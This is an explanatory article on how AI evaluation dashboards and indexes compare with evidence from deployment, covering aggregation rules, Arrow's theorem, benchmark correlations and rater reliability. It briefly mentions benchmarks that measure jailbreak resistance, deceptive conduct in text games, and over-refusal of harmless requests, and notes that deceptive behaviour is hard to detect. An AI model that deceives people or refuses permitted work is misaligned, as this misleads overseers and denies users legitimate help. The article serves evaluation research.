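# How AI evaluation dashboards compare with evidence from deployment

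## What do dashboards show, and what counts as evidence from deployment?

An AI evaluation dashboard summarises evaluation or monitoring results for people who did not collect them. Buyers, managers, regulators and journalists rely on dashboards because few of them could run the tests themselves. Evidence of what happens once people start using a system comes from other sources, such as logs, field studies, complaints and accident reports, and it does not always agree with the dashboard. In March 2026, for example, users of Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, were reporting that it had become worse, but Anthropic's tests and its own staff's use of the product did not at first reproduce the problem. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company eventually traced the complaints to three separate changes it had made and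 had resolved all three by April 20.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. An *index* is a single number computed from several test results or indicators. A *central report* is a set of figures compiled by a developer, head office, regulator or index publisher from its own tests or other people's data. A *frontline report* is an account or a count from people who use the system, work beside it or feel its effects. In the Claude Code case, the test results were a central report and the complaints were frontline reports. Both terms describe where a report comes from, and either kind can be wrong.

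### Three kinds of dashboard

In late 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, launched the AI Dashboard, a public comparison of models from competing developers. *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes its three leaderboards, for text, vision and risk, which rank models by their average score. The Risk Index averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower means safer. The tests cover help with virology questions that could serve good or bad ends, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), overconfidence on hard academic questions, false answers under pressure, and deceptive or harmful conduct in two sets of text-based games. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average at the time, 33.6. The Center runs every test itself, so the models face the same conditions, which is an advantage over comparing developers' own announcements. But the Risk Index doesn't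 include any observations of people using the models for their own purposes. The dashboard does include evidence from deployment for self-driving, taken from a community project that records when Tesla's driving software disengages.

Companies also monitor their own products. GitHub, which hosts software projects, offers customers dashboards on how their developers use Copilot, its coding assistant. Most of the figures come from *telemetry* (records that a deployed system produces automatically) sent by the developer's code editor. The dashboards show the number of active users, the share of suggestions that developers accept, lines of code added, and merged pull requests (proposed changes that a project has adopted). They leave out Copilot Chat activity on GitHub's website and in its mobile app. A developer who belongs to two organisations within one company appears on both organisations'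 dashboards but only once in the company's total, so the organisations' figures can add up to more than that total.

Copilot's "adoption multiplier" divides the average number of merged pull requests among engaged users by the average among passive users. In GitHub's example, 20 a month against 10 gives a multiplier of 2. GitHub presents this as the potential increase from becoming a more engaged user, but the ratio cannot establish that engagement causes the difference, because developers who already merge a lot of code have more occasions to use the assistant.

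An official summary, by contrast, collects reports from many organisations. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, has required named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of the crash. NHTSA charts these reports on a dashboard, and its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* lists their limits. Companies need not disclose how many vehicles they run or how far these travel, so the reports alone don't give crash rates. A manufacturer whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on customers to tell it about them, and one crash can appear twice if NHTSA cannot match the reports.

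### What counts as evidence from deployment

Deployment-level evidence means observations of an AI system in the setting where people use it, or of the outcomes of that use. Telemetry is the cheapest kind. The developer or the deploying firm collects it, and it covers usage, errors and timing for every session that sends a signal. It doesn't record what the user wanted or whether the output was good. It can also miss users entirely, because network settings can stop a code editor's signals from reaching GitHub. GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics now include more of your active users* (2026) announced server-side records to include those users. Privacy limits telemetry further. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) described three infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the company acknowledged that its privacy practices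 had made users' reports harder to investigate.

Field experiments compare people or sites that have the system with similar ones that do not, ideally assigned at random. Researchers usually run them, sometimes with the deploying firm. They give the best evidence of any source that the system caused a difference, but only for the people, tasks and software version in the trial. Other field studies only observe people at work. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, cite one in which staff with generative AI took on more tasks and found their work more intense and fragmented. A manager who saw only capability scores might have expected the system to save time. Schwartz and Waters complain that such studies are small and rarely share a structure, so nobody can compare findings across sites. The complaint is fair, though they are promoting their own testing forum as the remedy.

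In expert review, researchers or deploying firms ask people who know the job to judge AI outputs. These reviewers catch faults that automatic checks miss. For example, METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed a well-known coding benchmark's tests. Reviewers are expensive, so samples stay small. They also tend to judge an output outside the situation that produced it, and they do not see what it would have led to.

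User reports include complaints, ratings and messages sent through a feedback button. They come from people who know what they were trying to do, which logs do not record. The developer's support staff usually hold these reports. Faults go unreported when users do not notice them or do not bother to write. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes a more deliberate version, in which individuals submit reports about a particular system and an organisation pools the reports, looks for patterns and acts on what it finds. Most existing channels do not go that far. Schemes that pay outsiders to find flaws, for instance, collect individual reports without combining them into an evaluation.

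Incident reports record events that did harm or nearly did. Companies file some of them under legal duties like NHTSA's, while public databases take submissions or gather news stories. The difficulty lies in counting them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) separates three quantities that a raw count mixes together, and in their simplest form they multiply:

reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms that someone reports

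The number of reported harms can double even as the rate of harm per use halves. In an invented example, a system has 1 million uses in its first year and does harm once in 10,000 uses. One harm in ten is reported, which makes 10 reports. In the second year it has 2 million uses and does harm once in 20,000, but one harm in five is reported, which makes 20 reports. A count of zero is also hard to interpret. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that it may result from limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or luck.

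Outcome data measure what the system was meant to change, such as patients' recovery, software defects or customer waiting times. Hospitals, firms and statistical agencies often hold these records already, for other reasons. Outcome data come closest to measuring what decision-makers care about, but they are the weakest evidence of cause, because staffing, prices and much else change at the same time as the software. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, in *Position* (2024), therefore argue that governments should connect data on how companies integrate models, how people use the applications built on them, and what incidents and impacts follow. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adopts the same grouping and finds that organisations collect application data inconsistently and rarely to a common standard.

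### How NIST sorts monitoring after deployment

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to map this work in a March 2026 report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) began with 23 papers and a draft set of categories, and also asked three language models to suggest categories. They then held three online workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 federal specialists, 26 invited outside experts and 157 people from NIST's AI Consortium. These figures add up to 216, although the report gives the total as over 250. The reading list grew to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. The six final categories classify monitoring by its purpose, so one category may draw on several of the sources above.

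| Category | What it asks | Some problems that participants or papers raised |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Few reliable answer keys; gradual decline is hard to detect |
| Operational | Does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs lie scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Firms underuse telemetry and know little about who their users are |
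| Security | Does the system withstand attack and misuse? | Deceptive behaviour is hard to detect |
| Compliance | Does the system meet laws, standards and directives? | Little tracking of breaches of terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | No settled measures of benefit; incident logs miss diffuse harms |

Rao and colleagues documented what practitioners say they lack, but did not measure how common each problem is. To keep the task manageable, they also left out society-wide indicators and economic trends, which include much outcome data. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which they read as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject.

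Practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on methods, including field studies and incident monitoring. One participant said that an organisation can take months to approve a field study, even one exempt from the usual rules on human subjects. Another obstacle is that the correct answers a study needs to check the system's output may not exist, and those that do often arrive late or cost too much.

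Each public database of AI incidents uses its own criteria for what counts as an incident, and no central body receives reports. Participants did not know where to report a model's misbehaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and some worried that what gets recorded depends on news coverage. A harm that affects thousands of people slightly may not show up in any single case. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that a classification older than today's language models would put most new incidents under "other", and that revising it makes the old and new figures hard to compare.

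### Three questions to keep apart

When a dashboard and the field disagree, people tend to ask whether the number is wrong. That could mean three different things.

A dashboard score may not measure what its name suggests. GitHub's documentation suggests using acceptance rates to tell whether developers trust Copilot's output, but a developer may accept a suggestion because correcting it is quicker than typing. The Risk Index's "safest" model is the one with the lowest average over six tests, one of which concerns overconfidence on academic questions. A score's name can also be broader than the test behind it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) traces the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, to one outside evaluator's report of its accuracy on a particular version, MATH-500. Checking a score's name against its test requires no field data.

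A score may measure exactly what it names and still be a poor predictor of results in use. Schwartz and Waters give the example of an "11% hallucination rate" (hallucinations are false statements that a model presents as fact), which doesn't specify 11% of what, for whom or under which conditions. The three changes to Claude Code show different ways prediction can fail. The first lowered the default amount of reasoning. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much less delay, which may well have been accurate, but users minded the loss of intelligence more than Anthropic expected. The second contained a bug that affected only sessions left idle for over an hour, and unrelated internal experiments helped to hide it. The third, an instruction to keep answers short, passed weeks of testing before a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop on one of them. More testing would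 have caught the third change, but it probably would not have settled the first, which depended on what users prefer.

A dashboard that displays field data should report them faithfully. GitHub's totals were inaccurate while they omitted active users, and NHTSA's are inaccurate whenever they include the same crash twice. Even if NHTSA's charts reported the data perfectly, readers could not use them to rank companies by safety, because the companies' reports do not include the miles driven. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which takes automated driving as its main case, argues that operational records support a claim about a system's capability only when somebody states the assumptions that connect the two. The claim may be impossible to test afterwards if nobody designed the logs with it in mind.

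## How does a dashboard turn many results into one number?

An *aggregation rule* is the formula that turns several results into one. Publishers of AI dashboards usually average scores, average ranks, fit ratings to people's votes between pairs of answers, or estimate a hidden ability that would explain all the scores. The choice of rule can determine which model ranks first, even when everyone agrees on the test results.

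### Averaging scores

The weighted mean is the simplest rule:

index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s₁ to sₙ are a model's scores on n tests, and the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, is a weighted mean. So is the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, which weighted its six tests equally at launch.

With the six tests weighted equally, a model that does 12 points better at resisting jailbreaks improves its index by 2 points, and loses those 2 points if its overconfidence score gets 12 points worse. That makes sense only if a point on one test matters as much as a point on the other. But the overconfidence test compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy on academic questions, and there is no common unit for comparing that with resistance to attack. The choice of tests also affects how much each kind of behavior counts.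 Two of the six tests use text-based games, so conduct in games makes up a third of the index.

A test's effect on the overall ranking depends as much on the spread of its scores as on its official weight. If all models score within a point or two of each other on a test, that test can barely affect their order. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that scores vary little across models on WMDP-Chem, which measures knowledge relevant to chemical weapons. They vary widely on SOSBench-Chem, which measures how often models refuse harmful requests, with 30% of models refusing more than 80% of the requests and 25% refusing fewer than 40%. Averaging the two tests with equal weights would rank models almost entirely by their refusals.

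An average also needs a result for every test. If a publisher averages whatever results exist, a missing result on a hard test raises a model's average. The Center avoids this because it runs every test itself.

Averages can also become inputs to other indexes. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, regularly publishes a safety index of AI companies. *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) lists the Center's benchmarks as one of four indicators of safety performance. A company's overall result is therefore at least two rounds of combining scores away from the tests.

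### Averaging ranks

To avoid comparing points on different tests, a publisher can order the models on each test and average their positions. The *Borda count*, an eighteenth-century voting method, produces the same order by awarding points. With m models and ranks r₁ to rₙ on n tests:

Borda points = (m − r₁) + (m − r₂) + … + (m − rₙ)

Some leaderboards instead report a *mean win rate*, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins across all tests. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this measure ranks models exactly as the Borda count does.

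Ranks can be combined without a common scale, but they discard the size of the gaps between scores. The following example, with invented scores, shows how much the final number depends on the rule used to combine results.

| Model | Coding | Writing | Safety | Mean score | Mean rank | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 90 | 40 | 75.0 | 2.00 | 40 |
| B | 80 | 75 | 67 | 74.0 | 2.33 | 67 |
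| C | 96 | 91 | 30 | 72.3 | 1.67 | 30 |

Model A has the highest mean score, C has the best mean rank and B has the highest minimum. C is one point ahead of A in both coding and writing and ten points behind in safety, but each of these differences counts as one place in the ranking. The minimum suits a buyer who would reject a model for a serious weakness in any area. But it ignores every score except the worst, and it still assumes that 40 in safety is comparable with 40 in coding.

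Even if everyone agrees to use the mean, which model leads depends on the weights. Suppose coding and writing have equal weights. C leads if safety's weight is below about 9%, A leads between 9% and about 36%, and B leads above that. Weighting all three equally puts safety at 33%, so raising its weight by less than three percentage points would put B ahead of A. This is one reason to let readers change the weights.

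Rescaling the scores can also change the gaps between models. If the publisher rescales each test so that the worst of the three models gets 0 and the best gets 100, the means become 72 for A, 67 for C and 33 for B. B was one point behind the leader before rescaling and is now third, 39 points behind.

On a real leaderboard, the averaging method can change which model ranks first. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) reports results for eight models on a Stanford safety benchmark with four categories. GPT-5 has the highest average, 0.93, compared with 0.90 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. But Claude scores higher on content safety (0.88 to 0.83) and societal risks (0.97 to 0.95), and the two tie on legal and rights-related risks. GPT-5's lead comes entirely from system and operational risks, where it scores 0.98 and Claude scores 0.81. Averaging ranks over the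 four categories would put Claude first, with a mean rank of about 1.4 compared with 1.6 for GPT-5.

In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) proposed replacing the mean with a set of voting rules. They argue that these rules are more robust and can handle missing scores. The rules also make the condition for winning explicit, which an average does not.

### Ratings from votes and estimates of ability

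Some leaderboards have no test scores at all. Visitors to a chatbot arena see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. The publisher then fits a *Bradley–Terry model*, in which each AI system i has a strength θᵢ:

probability that i wins against j = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Software finds the model strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve on a different scale. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes.

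Missing comparisons matter little as long as other comparisons connect all the systems. Two chatbots that were never compared directly can still get comparable ratings if both were compared with a third. Topics that visitors ask about more often have more weight in the ratings. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so a high rating shows that people preferred a system's answers to the alternatives, but all of the answers may have been poor.

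The model also assumes that one strength per system is enough to predict how votes will split between any two systems. In an invented example, X wins 60% of votes against Y, Y wins 60% against Z, and Z wins 60% against X. If each pair gets the same number of votes, all three systems get the same rating, and the model wrongly predicts an even split in every pair.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, rests on a related idea, a *latent-ability model*. It treats ability as a hidden quantity and infers it from test results, much as examiners do when candidates have sat different papers. In its basic form:

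expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − d))

Here θ is the AI system's ability, d is the test's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two systems both have an ability of 1 and that a is 1 for both tests. One system has taken only an easy test (d = 0) and scores about 73%, while the other has taken only a hard test (d = 2) and scores about 27%. Averaging the available results would put them 46 points apart, but the latent-ability model would rate them equal. This works only if enough other systems have taken both tests, because the model uses their results to estimate how much harder one test is than the other.

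This makes the method attractive for comparisons over several years, when old systems have never taken the new tests and nobody runs new systems on the old ones. A test has the most influence when its difficulty is close to a system's level and its scores rise steeply with ability, while a test that every system passes adds almost nothing. The publisher does not set these weights directly. The zero point and the unit are conventions, so a score of 150 does not mean 50% more ability than a score of 100. The important assumption is that a single ability underlies all the scores. If a system is good at coding and bad at law, its estimated ability will depend on which of the two its testers happened to measure.

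### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about voting in 1950, and researchers have since applied it to leaderboards by treating the models as candidates and the tests as voters. It concerns rules that use only rankings, with at least three models and two tests. Suppose that such a rule must accept every possible combination of rankings and must always return a complete order without contradictions. Arrow proved that it cannot also meet all of these conditions:

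- If every test ranks X above Y, the overall ranking does too.
- No single test always determines the overall ranking.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how the tests rank X against Y, and not on where any other model stands.

Average ranks violate the last condition, known as *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives an example with nine tasks. Models 1 and 2 tie for first place with ten wins each in comparisons with the other models, and model 3 has seven. A fourth model is then added that ranks below model 2 on all nine tasks but below model 1 on only six. Model 2 gains nine wins and model 1 gains six, so model 2 now leads 19 to 16 (the paper prints 17, an error that does not affect the order), even though nothing about the first three models has changed.

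Gordienko and colleagues found the same effect in real data. They used results from HELM, a Stanford evaluation project, on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. For high-school world history, they ranked 15 models by accuracy, speed and length of answer, and averaged the ranks. They then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15. Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth overall, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude's speed rank by one place without changing GPT-3.5's. When they searched for similar reversals, they found them in 44 of the 57 subjects.

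Majority voting avoids the problem. It ranks X above Y if more measures favour X than favour Y, regardless of the other models. But these pairwise results can form a cycle, and then no ranking is consistent with all of them. In formal logic, GPT-4 is ahead of Qwen1.5 on two of three measures, Qwen1.5 is ahead of GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 is ahead of GPT-4 on two. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects when they searched through combinations of measures.

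The theorem applies only to rules that use rankings alone, as Zhang and Hardt make clear. It therefore doesn't show that every leaderboard is arbitrary, though people sometimes read it that way. If a publisher averages raw scores, adding model D cannot change the order of A and B. It can if the publisher first rescales the scores relative to the best and worst models, because D may be a new best or worst. The theorem doesn't cover averages because they depend on the sizes of the scores, but that brings back the problem of comparing points on different tests.

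The theorem also concerns rules that must handle every possible combination of rankings. Actual tests produce only some of these combinations, so a particular leaderboard can be free of contradictions. The practical question is how often that happens.

### When a consistent ranking is possible

*Beyond Arrow* gives three conditions under which majority voting always produces a consistent ranking that also meets Arrow's other requirements. Any one of them is enough, but the first two also require an odd number of measures.

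- **Single-peaked rankings:** the models can stand in a line, perhaps from smallest to largest, such that each measure has one best point on the line and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction.
- **Group-separable rankings:** within any set of three or more models, there is some smaller group that every measure places entirely at the top or entirely at the bottom.
- **Near-agreement:** any two measures disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

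The invented models A, B and C meet the single-peak condition. With the models in the order C, A, B, coding and writing results get worse from C to B, while safety results get better. Majority voting ranks the models C, A, B without contradiction, but the least safe model comes first because two of the three tests favour it by a single point. The conditions guarantee a consistent ranking, which is useful, but they don't establish whether the tests deserve equal votes.

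Gordienko and colleagues checked the conditions on 3,486 combinations of models and measures from the HELM data. In 46.5% of them, at least one condition held in all 57 subjects. For individual subjects, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.7% of cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. The 93.7% figure is a better guide to how common cycles are than the figure of 51 subjects, which came from a deliberate search for cycles.

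But most of that success comes from measures that are almost copies of each other. The data contained four accuracy measures, which differ only in how much extra text or formatting they allow around a correct answer. When the researchers used accuracy measures alone, the rankings were single-peaked in every subject for 99% of combinations. With one accuracy measure and two efficiency measures, majority voting was consistent in 80.8% of cases. Also, 60 of the 83 sets were random draws of only three to five models, and the conditions held less often as sets grew. A public leaderboard with dozens of models and conflicting goals would probably do worse.

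If the conditions fail, the paper recommends checking the majority results directly, since they may form a consistent ranking anyway. If they don't, one model may still be ahead of every other. If no model is, the publisher can report a shortlist, the smallest group whose members are all ahead of every model outside it, and let the buyer choose from it based on their priorities. Of 80 datasets on OpenML, a machine-learning data collection, only 4 met any of the conditions, but 40 had a consistent ranking. Another 21 had a clear winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 yielded a shortlist.

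A consistent ranking may also be partly due to luck. The researchers redrew the exam questions at random and compared the models again on accuracy, time and length. The original winner stayed ahead of every other model in 87.1% of the draws on average, and the full ranking stayed the same in 75.6%.

### Why varied tests make a ranking less stable

Zhang and Hardt also studied 18 existing benchmarks, seven that average scores and eleven that use win rates. They measured how much the order of the models differs between tasks within each benchmark, on a scale from 0 (all tasks give the same order) to 1 (the orders are unrelated), and called this *diversity*. They then looked for changes that should not matter but would alter the final ranking as much as possible. For benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of the correct answers with random ones, in a different proportion for each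 task, which narrows the gaps between models on a task without changing their relative performance. For benchmarks that use win rates, they took the top fifth of the models and added weaker ones.

More diverse benchmarks were less stable. The correlation between diversity and the share of model pairs that changed places was 0.96 among benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 among those that use win rates. The OpenLLM leaderboard, whose six tasks range from science questions to mathematics, had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst set of changes reversed 54% of its pairs. SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and 12% of its pairs changed places.

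The paper's word for these changes, "irrelevant", is debatable for averages, because adding random answers to a task has the same effect on the ranking as lowering the task's weight. The finding for averages therefore means that weights matter more when tests disagree, as one would expect. The researchers also searched for the worst case, and their search could shrink a task's weight to 1% of the largest or less. When they kept at least half of the answers in every task, 13% of OpenLLM's pairs changed places, but at least one model still moved by 45% of the length of the table, a large move for a leaderboard that many people read from the top.

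A publisher can make a ranking stable by choosing tests that all measure much the same thing, but this serves buyers poorly because they want to know about varied uses. When the tests are varied, small differences in rank are hard to trust unless the publisher can defend the exact weights.

### Do the tests agree enough to justify one number?

The usual defence of a single index is that scores on many benchmarks are strongly correlated. If every test ranked the models in the same order, any positive weights would produce that order too, and the choice of aggregation rule would hardly matter.

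Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) provide a good test of this defence in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, such as reasoning or bias. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best models barely beat the median one, and four whose scores seemed to depend on whether a model formatted its answer correctly. They then compared how the remaining 48 benchmarks rank the models.

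The defence holds up fairly well for capability. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks correlate with each other about as strongly as benchmarks within each group do, and summarisation is the only clear exception. When the researchers predicted models' answers to individual questions, using separate abilities for reasoning and knowledge instead of a single ability improved the predictions by only 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These results support a latent-ability index like the one Epoch publishes. They also suggest that a dashboard with separate bars for "reasoning" and "knowledge" may be showing nearly the same thing twice.

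There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on these correlations. The openly available models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and almost any test will separate the smallest from the largest. Buyers usually compare a few models near the top, where the order can still vary from test to test. The benchmarks also included only tasks that a model completes in a single reply and that software can score, so the results don't cover long jobs with many steps.

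Some of the agreement may come from how the tests are built. Across the benchmarks labelled with reasoning, comprehension or refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as well as a shared concept did. When the researchers grouped the benchmarks only by whether a language model graded them, the effect of the concept disappeared. Two tests may therefore agree partly because their scores reflect the same grader's preferences.

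The defence mostly fails for safety. Benchmarks meant to measure refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often correlate weakly, and sometimes negatively, with others meant to measure the same thing. Models that score better on refusal also tend to score worse on over-refusal (turning down harmless requests), so averaging the two can make very different models look alike. A model that refuses everything would average 50, because it would score 100 for refusing harmful requests and 0 for accepting harmless ones. A model that refuses nothing would also average 50, with those scores reversed, and so would one that decides by coin toss, with about 50 on each.

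Benchmark labels can also be misleading. BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias benchmark in announcements of recent commercial models, but its rankings are closer to those of reasoning benchmarks than to those of other bias benchmarks. Its questions describe ambiguous situations in which the correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may get them wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. If an index counts this score under safety, a more capable model may look less biased than it is.

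Desai and colleagues interpret the weak correlations cautiously. Safety may consist of several different things, in which case good tests of it would not agree. They also did not remove the effect of general ability, which probably drives results on many of the benchmarks at once. Whatever the cause, correlations between capability tests don't justify averaging safety tests. On the Center's own dashboard, for example, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first for both text and vision at launch but ninth on the Risk Index.

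The Risk Index makes more sense as a composite like the Apgar score, which Desai and colleagues mention. The Apgar score is a quick check on newborn babies that combines five distinct signs. The signs need not correlate, because the score was never supposed to measure one underlying trait. If the index is defended this way, its publisher would have to justify the weights on other grounds, such as how much harm each type of failure does. Equal weights are hard to justify on those grounds when the tests range from virology to overconfidence.

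### When the number moves and the model does not

Publishers revise their indexes, usually because models are close to full marks on some of the tests. Artificial Analysis therefore gives each edition of its Intelligence Index a version number. Changing the tests, weights or scoring can change a model's number even if the model stays the same.

Model A in the invented example has a mean of 75. Suppose the publisher decides the coding test has become too easy and replaces it with a harder one, on which A scores 35, B 45 and C 30. A's mean drops to 55, B's to 62.3 and C's to 50.3. Someone who sees only the headline number would learn that A has dropped 20 points and lost the lead to B, but A's coding ability and its writing and safety results have not changed.

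The benchmarks that Desai and colleagues excluded include bAbI, a test of simple reasoning. Its instructions ask for a single-word answer, but the correct answer to 52 of the 1,000 questions is a two-step route, such as "west north". A model that follows the instructions gets these questions wrong, and 47 of the models got all 52 wrong. Rewriting one line of the instructions could raise a model's score by up to 5.2 points.

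Vote-based ratings and latent-ability estimates can change even when the rules stay the same. The publisher calculates all the values together, so new votes, models or tests can alter the estimated strength of a system that nobody has retested. The new estimate may well be better because it uses more evidence. But these shifts complicate comparisons between the index and field data over time, because a drop that coincides with a rise in complaints may come from the revision. It is safest to recalculate the old results under the new rules. If the publisher has not done that, only scores from the same edition are comparable.

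## What disagreement can a single number hide?

A system that scores 70% at every site has the same average as one that scores 95% at half its sites and 45% at the rest. A single number can also hide disagreement among graders, between defensible ways of scoring the same test runs, and between tests of the same model with different software around it. Readers need different information to detect each kind of disagreement.

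### Groups and sites

In the following invented example, a company replaces the AI system that answers its customers' requests.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 90% of 900 | 50% of 100 | 86.0% |
| New system | 93% of 300 | 60% of 700 | 69.9% |

The new system does better than the old one on both easy and hard cases, yet its overall rate is 16.1 points lower, an example of Simpson's paradox. The overall rate is an average weighted by the share of each kind of case. Easy cases made up 90% of the old system's work but only 30% of the new system's, so the overall rate is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 50 = 86 for the old system and 0.3 × 93 + 0.7 × 60 = 69.9 for the new one. Perhaps the new system handled more hard cases because staff trusted it with them.

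*Standardisation* removes the difference by applying one mix to both systems.

| Common mix | Old system | New system | New system's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% easy, 10% hard | 86.0% | 89.7% | 3.7 points |
| 50% easy, 50% hard | 70.0% | 76.5% | 6.5 points |
| 30% easy, 70% hard | 62.0% | 69.9% | 7.9 points |

If the mix of cases had not changed, better performance would have raised the dashboard's figure by 3.7 points. The shift towards hard cases lowered it by 19.8 points, so the dashboard shows a fall of 16.1.

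The new system is better on both easy and hard cases, so it leads whenever both systems are scored on the same mix. If it scored only 88% on easy cases, the old system would lead whenever more than five-sixths of the cases were easy. The winner would then depend on the mix, so a buyer should compare the systems using their own deployment mix.

Standardisation can also go wrong. Staff have to classify cases before the system handles them, because labelling a case "hard" after watching the system fail makes the comparison circular. And if a new system itself makes the mix harder, for example because its confusing replies turn easy requests into difficult follow-ups, that change is part of its performance, and standardising would hide a real fault.

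Real differences between groups are often less dramatic than a full reversal. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) tested how well models detect sexism in YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. It scored them on macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives sexist and non-sexist comments equal weight. Over all three dialects, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.799 and AraBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task, scored 0.771. Terra's lead was 0.061 on Moroccan comments, 0.024 on Saudi ones and 0.005 on Egyptian ones, and only the Moroccan lead was clearly larger than chance would explain. A platform that moderates Egyptian comments would therefore have little reason to switch to Terra based on the overall result. However, each dialect had fewer than 470 test comments, so some of the variation between dialects may also be due to chance.

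Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, call the general problem "distributional concealment". Their examples include IBM's Watson, whose performance did not carry over between sites, and SafeRent, a tenant-screening score that obscured disparities by race and by use of housing vouchers. These cases show that the problem occurs in deployed systems, but a collection of documented failures cannot show how often averages are misleading.

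To detect a hidden disagreement, readers need the success rate and number of cases for each group, for every system and period being compared. They can then recalculate the overall success rate for their own mix of cases, check whether the mix has shifted, and estimate how much of a difference could be due to chance.

### Raters

The summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts read the evidence and give the companies letter grades in the areas they know. Each expert decides how to weigh the indicators within an area. The Institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, then averages the experts' grades in each area and averages the six results.

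Anthropic came first with 2.66, which the Index reports as a C+. Its grades by area range from D+ for existential safety to B+ for information sharing. Readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed, because the Institute keeps individual grades confidential. For example, an average of 2.0 could come from three reviewers who all gave a C, or from three who gave an A, a C and an F.

The written findings show that the panel disagreed in places. On accountability at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. Readers can't tell whether the reviewers' grades differed by a third of a grade or by two grades. All three companies got an F in that area, which limits how far apart the grades can have been, since an average near zero requires mostly very low grades. Grades that average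 to a C can differ much more, and the leading companies' overall scores are in that part of the scale.

Some of the Index's conclusions depend more than others on who did the grading. The Index calls existential safety the industry's weakest area, but not every reviewer graded every area, so part of the gap could come from stricter reviewers grading that one. The order of companies within an area is more reliable if the same reviewers graded every company. The panel has also gained a member since the previous edition, so a small change in a company's score may not reflect a change at the company.

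Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, give a much fuller account of how their raters differed. Three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health, using eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. The researchers measured reliability with the *intraclass correlation*, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. It was 0.269 for a single psychiatrist and 0.525 for the average of all three. The improvement follows a standard formula, in which r is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters:

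reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

By this formula, using nine psychiatrists would raise the figure above 0.75, which is excellent under the paper's guidelines. But that would only mean that another nine from the same population would produce similar averages. The individual psychiatrists could disagree as much as before.

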